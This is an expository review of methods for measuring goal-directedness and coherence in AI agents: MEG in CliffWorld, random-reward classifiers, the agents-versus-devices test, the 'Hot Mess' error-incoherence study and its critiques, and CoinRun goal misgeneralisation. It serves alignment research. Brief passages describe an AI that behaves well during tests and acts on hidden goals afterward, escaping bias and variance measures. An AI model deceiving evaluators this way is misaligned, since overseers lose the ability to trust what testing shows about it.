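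Doubling every reward leaves MEG unchanged, because the best β halves. An agent scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions. An agent that chooses among four moves 100 times can reach 100 × log 4, or about 139 nats, so a tester comparing matches of different lengths should divide by the number of decisions. β can be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. Its failures are as unlikely to be accidental as the other mouse's successes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random play.

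One of their theorems is useful for long games. If an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through some earlier state of the world, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. A tester could therefore look for evidence in the full state of a match five minutes ahead instead of waiting for the result. For the same reason, a high goal-directedness score for an intermediate state does not show that the agent values that state for its own sake.

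### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one extra square towards it. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

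In one experiment, each agent acted at random for a fixed share of the time, between 10 and 90 per cent, and otherwise chose the best action. In another, the goal grew from one square to four, and the agent followed the best policy for each version. Every agent received two MEG scores, one for the environment's own reward and one for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find.

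| Policy | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random actions | 0.003 | 0.10 |
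| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the actions become random, as they should, but the score for the environment's reward falls very early. The best policy for a single goal square scores 37.8, while an agent that acts at random only a tenth of the time scores 2.4. The likely reason is that the predicted policies often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make ones that lose a lot, whereas these agents were as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. The procedure lowers β until the predicted policy loses as much reward as the agent did, and at that β the policy also predicts the agent's good moves poorly. A trained agent could pursue one goal steadily and still get a low score if its mistakes did not fit this pattern.

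The score for the environment's reward also drops as the goal gets larger, apart from a small rise at four squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well at an easier task, so doing well at it is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for the best function found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the environment's reward does. The fitted goal is therefore narrower than the one the agent was optimal for. In the one-square version, the fitted function scored lower than the environment's reward, so the search evidently missed a better function.

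All of these agents followed the best policy, with or without added randomness. The experiments therefore check that MEG gives sensible results on known cases, but do not show how it changes as a network trains.

MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of an agent are not enough. If the tester omits the variable the agent actually pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. A score also holds only for the situations in the sample. Two agents that differ only in their opening move may spend the rest of the game in different situations and score very differently. A function that fits in familiar situations may only be correlated with the agent's real goal, so the test can miss goal misgeneralisation.

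### Random rewards against random policies

MEG starts from a policy and looks for the goal that predicts it best. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. The simpler way is to pick a random action for every state. The other is to give every transition between states a random reward between −1 and 1, and then pick a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

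G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but policies with a high G are optimal for far more reward functions than others. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ policies, a little over a million, so drawing policies uniformly at random produces each one about once in a million tries. If optimizing for random reward functions produces a certain policy five times in a million tries, its G is about 5.

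Counting this way is infeasible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They mix equal numbers of policies from the two sources and train the classifier to output p, the probability that a given policy came from random rewards. Bayes' rule then gives G = p/(1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.9 has G = 9. They also use a version in which only some transitions carry a reward. Such reward functions are simpler and require an agent to look further ahead, so this version is closer to the idea of a single definite goal.

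For their main test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. Every action was deterministic, and in every state at least one action left the agent where it was. They calculated an optimal policy for half of the environments and picked a random policy for the other half. The classifiers had to tell the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards.

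The most useful feature was how often a policy chose to stay put for good. The next most useful were the number of states directly reachable from those on the policy's path and then the number of steps before the policy began to repeat itself. Optimal policies stayed put less and passed through states with more exits. This agrees with earlier theoretical work by Alex Turner and colleagues on why optimal policies tend to keep more options available. Combining the features added only 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method.

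These clues show that a policy keeps moving and avoids dead ends. An agent with many good habits would do the same, so a high rating does little to distinguish strong coherence from contextual heuristics. Comparing policies for rewards in a few places with policies for rewards everywhere might have helped more, but the classifiers could not tell them apart in these environments. When Xu and Rivera made the results of actions random, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifiers had little to detect.

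Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a small driving game in OpenAI's Gym, a standard collection of test environments. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions. An agent earns 20 points for delivering a passenger, loses 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and otherwise loses 1 per step. They trained 50 agents on random rewards in about 1 per cent of the states and 50 on random rewards in every state, for 10,000 episodes each. Classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart with little error, but they firmly placed agents trained on Taxi's real reward in the group with rewards everywhere, although that reward is fairly sparse.

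Xu and Rivera also changed 70 to 80 actions in trained Taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer optimal for any assignment of long-term values to states. The classifiers' ratings hardly changed, which Xu and Rivera took as strong evidence that the classifiers were detecting something else, such as how often an agent stays where it is. They call the whole set of Taxi results inconclusive.

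Two of the Taxi tests followed agents through training, a small-scale version of what DragonGod asked for. In one, the classifier's rating stayed flat after the first few episodes. This result means little, because the same sort of classifier could not recognise a taxi stuck in a loop. The other test used a definition of coherence by John Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth. It compares the value that an agent has learned for an action with the discounted value of the best action that follows, and counts a gap between them as incoherence. The gap grew with training. But Wentworth's definition assumes that actions bring no immediate reward, and every step in Taxi has a positive or negative reward. A perfectly trained agent would have a gap equal to that reward, so the growing gap does not show that the agents became less coherent. Xu and Rivera also doubted that the comparison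 was fair.

### Agents and devices

Both methods compare the single-goal explanation with random behaviour. This baseline is too weak to settle the dispute, because the habits that shard theorists expect would also predict behaviour much better than random choice.

An older test has a better rival. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent, meaning something that pursues a goal, and not a device, meaning something that follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. The calculation weighs two mixtures of predictions. The agent mixture is

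M_g = Σ_u w_u · π_u(actions | observations)

where π_u is a player that nearly always takes the best action for the utility function u and occasionally acts at random. The weight w_u is larger for functions with a short description, which penalises the made-to-measure functions behind the triviality problem. The device mixture M_d is a similar weighted sum over rules that have no goal. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

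P(agent | actions, observations) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A simplified case with one goal and one rule shows that the test provides evidence only when the two predict different moves. The goal is "get the cheese", the rule is "always go right", and each allows a 10 per cent chance of the opposite move. If the cheese is on the right five times running and the mouse goes right each time, both explanations fit equally well, and the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 0.5. If the cheese then appears on the left and the mouse follows it, that move had a probability of 0.9 under the goal and only 0.1 under the rule, so the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.9. After a second such move it is almost 0.99.

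A richer device could follow the rule "go left if the cheese is on the left, otherwise go right", and its predictions would match the goal's perfectly. The tester would then have to choose between them by description length, which depends on the language used to write the descriptions. In a two-way choice, the goal has hardly any advantage. In a large maze with many starting points, a list of correct turns becomes very long while the goal stays short, so a penalty on length favours the goal. According to Xu and Rivera, however, Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

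The probability would also be a poor way to compare checkpoints. After ten moves like the last two in the example, it is indistinguishable from 1, so every later checkpoint would get the same score. A tester could instead track the logarithm of M_g/M_d per decision, which keeps rising as the goal predicts better than the rules by a wider margin.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposed a definition in 2023 that needs no catalogue of devices. As Xu and Rivera describe it, the definition compares the length of a goal's description with the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the agent does. An agent scores highly if some goal has a short description but only a long program could achieve it as well as the agent does. The scout that walks in circles would score low, because a few lines of code could do as well. No algorithm can find the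 shortest program in every case, so a tester could only approximate the score.

### The objection that there is nothing objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that all such scores describe how well a system fits someone's formal model of it, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from other mice. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. One can always add another condition, and the behaviour seen so far generally does not settle which description is right.

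Rajcic and Søgaard also look for counterexamples to MEG in unusual cases. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a random walk looks the same as an optimal search. This is a weak objection, because MEG is zero for any outcome that the agent cannot influence. They concede that this may also answer their example of a stone that craves cheese.

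The case of two mice is harder to dismiss because the causal models behind MEG treat everything outside the agent as a fixed environment with some randomness. Both mice can smell the same cheese and they move at the same time, so each one's best move depends on what the other chooses. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. StarCraft poses the same kind of problem, and in Dota 2 ten heroes act at once.

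They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a narrow test, since it used raw weights from separately trained networks. In 2024, Xu and Rivera had some success using a network's activity while it runs. Their classifiers could often distinguish copies of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, that had received feedback on every word fragment from copies that had received it on only one or ten. But this result shows a trace of the training method, and treating it as evidence of goals requires the further assumption that sparse feedback produces them.

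The best reply is that goal-directedness is relative to a model, but checkpoints can still be compared. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. If a tester fixes the variables, candidate goals, starting positions and opponents in advance, whether one checkpoint scores higher than another is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions plainly and keep to suitable settings.

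Games are fairly suitable for this test because the tester can set up positions where similar goals predict different moves. For example, "win" and "win within twenty minutes" predict different moves whenever a slow, safe victory is available. The tester doesn't yet need to separate goals that never predict different moves in the game. But this approach works only if the ranking of the checkpoints stays the same under reasonable changes to the variables used to define utility. If the later checkpoint scores higher when utility depends on buildings and lower when it depends on armies, the ranking reflects the choice of variables rather than the effects of training.

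If AlphaStar's opponent is a saved copy that no longer learns, it becomes part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld, and the two-mice problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one. However, the score then applies only to play against that opponent. A good player varies its openings so that opponents cannot prepare for them. If the candidate goal is to win, an agent that alternates between two equally good openings gets the same MEG score as one that always uses the same opening. But if the tester fits the utility function to each agent's play, the agent with a fixed opening can score higher, because its fitted function can assign extra value to the positions that this opening leads to.

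### What blocks the measures in StarCraft

No published study has applied MEG, Xu and Rivera's ratio or the agent-and-device test to AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Access to the weights is one obstacle, but the exact calculations would be infeasible even with full access. MEG's formula sums over every available action, and AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ at each step. Calculating Q backwards means visiting every state that could occur, which is feasible for 40 squares but not for StarCraft. The algorithms also assume that the player sees the whole state, whereas AlphaStar sees part of the map and relies on memory for the rest.

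MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating Q from random samples of play or with variational methods, which replace an exact calculation with the closest fit from a simpler family. Either would give an approximate lower bound. In StarCraft, this would mean training a new agent for each candidate goal and each value of β, and AlphaStar's league took 44 days to train. The new agent would also have to play about as well as the one under test. A weak player predicts a Grandmaster's moves poorly even if both have the same goal, so a low score might reflect only the tester's smaller budget. Xu and Rivera's method also requires training many agents, in this case on random rewards, and they used 100 for Taxi, which has 500 states.

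A smaller version of MEG is feasible, because for a single decision the formula needs only the expected utility of each option. Starting from a saved position, a tester could make the agent's army attack, hold or retreat for a few seconds, then let the agent play the rest of the match. Repeating this 400 times per option gives each win rate a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If the agent wins 60 per cent of the matches after attacking, 50 per cent after holding and 40 per cent after retreating, a model with β = 10 predicts that it will attack 67 per cent of the time, hold 24 per cent and retreat 9 per cent. The tester would fit β on half of the positions and score the predictions on the other half. The same matches would also yield figures for territory, kills and resources, so the tester could compare several candidate goals without running more matches.

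This test would not measure coherence in the many small decisions between the large ones. Grouping 10²⁶ actions into three options is also a choice of variables that may change the result. The test would need 1,200 part-matches per position for each checkpoint. DI-star is the obvious agent to test because its weights are public.

Hidden information is a further problem, because an agent can pursue its goal sensibly and still walk into an ambush. A measure that judges the move by the enemy's true position will score the agent as less goal-directed than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to find an agent's internal beliefs, and compares its behaviour with those beliefs as well as with the facts. The equivalent for a StarCraft agent would be to read from its memory where it expects the enemy army to be, and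 judge its attack against that expectation. The paper also cites a 2016 result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything and can design new environments for the agent, and the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet those conditions, and neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five plays optimally.

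## Measuring whether repeated attempts fail in the same way

MEG and similar measures need a model of the goals or rules an agent might follow, and most need more computation than is practical for StarCraft. A simpler test takes less computation and needs only a correct result to compare with and an agent that can attempt the same task many times. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because the goal keeps leading it to the same mistake. If no stable goal lies behind its failures, they should vary from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a numerical measure and applied it to language models. Nobody has published the same measurement for AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

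### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two agents each answer it four times. The first answers 12 every time. The second answers 8, 12, 8 and 12. Every answer misses by 2, so both agents have an average squared error of 4, but the first has a consistent fault while the second is right on average and unreliable. Statisticians separate the two kinds of failure with the formula

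Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. The first agent has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 4.

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance and the error over all the questions in a test and divide one by the other:

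Error-incoherence = Σᵢ Variance(qᵢ) / Σᵢ Error(qᵢ)

A score of 0 means the agent makes the same errors on every attempt, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from variation between attempts. Statisticians usually apply the formula by retraining a model many times and comparing the copies. Hägele and colleagues instead use one trained model and vary only the randomness in its answers. This gives each checkpoint its own score, so checkpoints can be compared.

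Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which gives a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A larger model might have a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, which gives a total error of 0.08 and an error-incoherence of 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The larger model has a fifth of the total error and a lower variance, but its error-incoherence is three times as high because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

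Low error-incoherence is also limited evidence for strong coherence, since contextual heuristics can fail consistently. If a StarCraft agent has learned to chase any retreating unit, it will run into the same ambush every time the tester restores the position, and almost all of its error will be bias. Low error-incoherence therefore does not show that an agent has a stable wrong goal, though high error-incoherence is some evidence against one.

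### The models and tasks

The team tested three commercial models that were at the frontier in summer 2025, when they did the work: Claude Sonnet 4, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. All three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. To compare sizes, the team used Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and the same basic design throughout. The models attempted four kinds of task:

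- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model edits real code and automatic tests check the result
- questions about self-preservation and other safety topics, both as multiple choice and with the options removed
- an artificial optimisation task, for which the team trained small models of their own

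The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different random sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. In the main GPQA results, the commercial models gave a probability for every option instead of picking one, so that uncertainty could appear in the probabilities rather than as different answers across attempts.

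Probabilities need a different version of the formula. If y is the correct answer, f is the model's prediction on one attempt and f̄ is its average prediction, then

E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

The left side is the average cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term on the right replaces squared bias, and the second replaces variance. The average of the probabilities is geometric, taken over their logarithms. The team repeated the analysis with ordinary squared differences (the Brier score) and found the same pattern.

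On SWE-bench, each automatic test was recorded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a model's results were compared with a row of all ones. The answer key was assumed to be right throughout, so if a test wrongly rejects good code, a model that fails it every time is counted as biased.

### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal-sized groups by how much reasoning a model used on average, then calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length for every model they tested on GPQA and on SWE-bench, where length meant the number of actions. It also rose with length on the safety questions, though some of those results were noisier. When they removed the answer options, they had no right answer to measure bias against, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the spread. With few exceptions, the spread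 also grew with length. In one of the most variable cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole trend. To check this, the team split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave the same result.

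*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, accepts that longer attempts scatter over more answers, but suggests that this comes from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument can do so for more of them. Longer attempts would then vary more no matter who was reasoning. Something similar would happen in a game, where two replays can differ more after ten minutes than after one. A tester should compare checkpoints over the same stretch of game time, so that this effect is roughly equal for all of them.

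Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a different effect from an attempt happening to run long. It improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suspects that larger budgets help models notice and undo mistakes, but the companies do not publish how the budgets work. Averaging several attempts helped much more. When o4-mini attempted each GPQA question 320 times, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. An agent in the middle of a match can't average several versions of an attack, but it can see the result of its last move and adjust, and an agent with a steady goal should do so.

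The length result is the paper's clearest finding and holds across different companies' models and several kinds of task, but it may have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single score lumps together at least three mechanisms, each with its own cause and remedy.

### Larger models

The results for size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though they call the rise noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error there. Results on GPQA were similar.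 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models also became much more accurate with size, but on the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence trended upward only for Gemma 3. Across Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The artificial task comes closer to a test of goal pursuit. The team wrote a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of the function

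f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position in four dimensions and b is the lowest point. The matrix A sets the shape of the valley, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The optimiser produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, with all the numbers written as digits. The team then ran each transformer on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points, and measured the bias and variance of its final positions.

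Larger transformers followed the optimiser's path for longer and finished closer to the minimum. As size increased, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But these transformers always chose their most probable next digit, so they would have repeated the same path exactly from the same starting point. The variance therefore comes from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem. The transformers also learned by copying an optimiser's steps, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned from the results of their own actions.

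The third piece of evidence is a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the paper, first published on his blog in 2023. Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations.

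The survey asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, which is nearly DragonGod's definition of strong coherence. But it also asked how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess", and a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an entity can score differently on the two. A thermostat is easy to describe with one simple goal. Google has many goals that are hard to summarise, but its departments do not necessarily work against each other. The rankings are also the opinions of eleven people. They show that people find simple things easier to describe with one goal, but they are weak evidence about what training does to an agent.

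### The critique and the replies

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, criticized both the paper and the blog post announcing it. He thought the paper could have honestly reported that error-incoherence rises with task length, but he objected to its claims about model size and the conclusions drawn from them. By his reading, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, Gemma 3 became less error-incoherent with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

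He also objected to the ratio itself. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would get a score near 1, though it hardly ever errs, and he saw no reason to rule out that such a model could pursue goals against his interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

He also objects that the formula counts consistent failures from lack of ability as bias, which the paper associates with pursuing the wrong goal. In the optimiser experiment, the smaller transformers consistently stopped short of the lowest point, and the formula recorded this as bias. But they stopped short because they could not follow the path, and nothing suggests that they were aiming anywhere else. The same problem would arise with game agents. An agent that never learned to detect invisible units will lose to them every time, and its error will be pure bias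 even though it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

RobertM concluded that the experiments could not support predictions about superintelligent AI, and would not have even if the results had been the opposite. An AI could deliberately behave well during tests and so look friendly and error-incoherent.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the team agreed with some of this. The author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence.

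Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper, but he defended the paper. He said that two of its three main comparisons by size showed a clear increase in error-incoherence and the third was mixed. That is correct, but the clear increases came from the survey and the optimiser experiment, while the mixed result came from the only comparison that measured working language models. He summarised the evidence more cautiously, saying that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task.

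Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM disagree more deeply about what such measurements can predict. Sohl-Dickstein argued that trends in small systems have often held as systems grew, and he trusts measured trends in bias and variance more than thought experiments about superintelligence. He thinks a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. But a test can detect that bias only if it gives the AI an opportunity to produce the outcome and compares the result with the right target. If the AI waits until after the test to act, its deception won't show up in either bias or variance.

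A commenter made a better case for the measure's relevance, based on the common fear that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations while its intended goal does not. Such an AI would know which action best served its wrong goal and would have little reason to vary it, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures in a highly capable system would be some evidence against that fear, although the commenter did not know how much.

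The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues uses the term "error incoherence" in most places, and one of its headings describes the relationship between error incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. The original post presented the results as evidence about how future AI will fail, while the revision calls them "a piece of evidence". A new paragraph explains that the method needs well-defined targets, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals. The revision keeps the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

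The disputed parts of the paper changed less. Its appendices use "error-incoherence", but the abstract keeps the sentences RobertM criticised, including the one that calls larger models "more incoherent" in several settings. The conclusion still predicts that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. The experiments support that prediction much better for longer tasks than for larger models.

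### Replaying games from a saved state

To apply the measure to a game agent, a tester can treat a saved position as the question and each replay from it as an attempt:

1. Collect positions from many matches and save the agent's memory along with the game.
2. Restore a position, change only the random seed and let the agent play on against a frozen opponent.
3. Record the result after a fixed amount of game time, and repeat at least 30 times.
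4. Calculate bias and variance against a target set in advance, and add them up over all the positions.

Hägele and colleagues tested o3-mini on GPQA and found that about 30 attempts per question gave stable averages over a set of questions, but not for individual questions. A tester should therefore replay many positions 30 times each, rather than a few positions thousands of times. With 200 positions, this requires 6,000 part-matches per checkpoint.

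The obvious target is a win, but it makes the measure almost useless. Call a win 1 and a loss 0, and let p be the share of replays that the agent wins. The SWE-bench version of the formula gives a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to an error of 1 − p, so the error-incoherence from that position is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

This measure of incoherence equals the win rate, so a checkpoint that wins 30 per cent of replays scores 0.3, and a later one that wins 80 per cent scores 0.8. Training would seem to make the agent's failures less coherent even if it had only made them rarer.

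The tester therefore has to record how the agent lost as well as whether it did. Suppose two agents both win 40 per cent of replays from a position. The first loses all the others by running out of resources. The second loses 20 per cent that way, 20 per cent to a failed attack and 20 per cent to an ambush. Using the Brier score, with pⱼ for the frequency of each outcome j, wins included,

Error-incoherence = (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²) / 2(1 − p_win)

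The first agent scores 0.48/1.2 = 0.40 and the second 0.72/1.2 = 0.60. The score now reflects the difference between them, but it still rises with the win rate. If the first agent won 80 per cent of replays and lost the rest in the same way as before, it would score 0.80. Also reporting the chance that two randomly chosen losses are of the same kind would help. This chance is 1 for the first agent and 1/3 for the second, however often they win.

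The tester should choose positions from which a strong reference player nearly always wins, because the formula counts a loss as bias even if a perfect player would also have lost. The agent should also sample its actions in the same way at every checkpoint. An agent that always takes its most probable action may repeat itself exactly, at least in a game without chance events, and would then show no variance at any stage of training.

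It makes sense to compare results rather than individual moves, because an agent with one steady goal may make different moves each time and still reach the same result, correcting for accidents on the way. Reaching the same result through different moves is better evidence of goal pursuit than repeating a fixed sequence.

### When the best play is random

A commenter on RobertM's post objected that perfect players would count as incoherent under the measure, because the best strategy in games with hidden information often involves choosing at random.

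Suppose an attacker can strike base A or base B, and the defender, who cannot see the attacking army, can guard only one of them. An attack on A wins the match 80 per cent of the time if A is unguarded, and an attack on B wins 60 per cent of the time if B is unguarded. An attack on a guarded base wins 20 per cent of the time. An attacker that always strikes the same base will meet a defender who has learned to guard it, and will win only 20 per cent of its matches. If the attacker strikes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, it wins 44 per cent whichever base the defender guards:

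- if the defender guards A: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44
- if the defender guards B: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44

No other plan guarantees as much. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and when both sides play their best mixture, neither can gain by changing. A defender playing its best mixture guards A 60 per cent of the time, which gives an attack on either base a 44 per cent chance of winning. Since both options have the same expected utility, choosing between them at random is compatible with strong coherence.

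A tester who decided in advance that A was the right target would count 60 per cent of the attacker's choices as errors and give it an error-incoherence of 0.4. Counting losses as errors instead does not solve the problem, because the attacker loses more than half its matches, some at A and some at B, even though it plays perfectly. Sohl-Dickstein says the measure is separate from how consistent an agent's successful attempts are, but in a contest between equals the best play still produces many varied losses.

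A tester can distinguish useful randomness from confusion by going back to the saved position and forcing each option in turn, as in the smaller version of MEG. The variation is harmless if the options the agent mixes win about equally often, but it is a mistake if the agent often picks an option that wins much less.

Whether an attack looks like a mistake depends on the opponent. Against a frozen defender that guards A 80 per cent of the time, attacking A wins 32 per cent of matches and attacking B wins 52 per cent. An attacker that keeps to its 40–60 mixture would seem to be making a mistake whenever it attacks A, although the same mixture protects it against defenders that adapt. AlphaStar trained in a league with exploiters that looked for predictable habits, so a fair test would use a similarly varied pool of opponents.

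## Testing whether the goal holds in unfamiliar situations

A StarCraft agent that trains only on maps where the enemy base is in the north-east might learn to find the base and destroy it, or it might learn to send its army north-east and attack whatever it meets there. Both policies get the same MEG and error-incoherence scores on the training maps, so researchers have to test the agent on a map with the base somewhere else to find out which one it learned.

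This kind of difference between training and testing is called a distribution shift. A test of strong coherence needs one, because both camps expect the agent to play well in familiar situations. But if the tester changes so much that the agent can no longer play at all, the tester can't learn anything about its goals from its moves. Useful changes keep the rules and controls the same but separate things that always went together in training.

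### Losing the goal and losing the skill

In a new situation, an agent may keep the goal its designers intended and keep earning a high reward. It may lose its competence, as a mouse that has memorised a list of turns would if it started from a different square. Or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

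Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition on the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment, but the agent mixture predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does. They checked the definition on scripted walkers in a 20-by-20 grid. A walker that took the shortest path to the real goal had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, as did one that headed for the goal's former location. A walker that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The probability therefore distinguishes the incompetent walker from the two competent ones, and the reward distinguishes the competent walker with the wrong goal from the one with the right goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

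Goal misgeneralisation is a problem for an agent's designers, but it is not evidence against strong coherence. An agent that goes to the same wrong place from every starting point fits a single utility function as well as one that goes to the right place. It would be evidence against strong coherence if the agent stayed competent but pursued different things in different situations, in a way that no single ranking of outcomes could explain.

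### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

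A raw success rate can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. It suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Any similar test in StarCraft needs such a baseline to show how often an agent indifferent to the target would still reach it.

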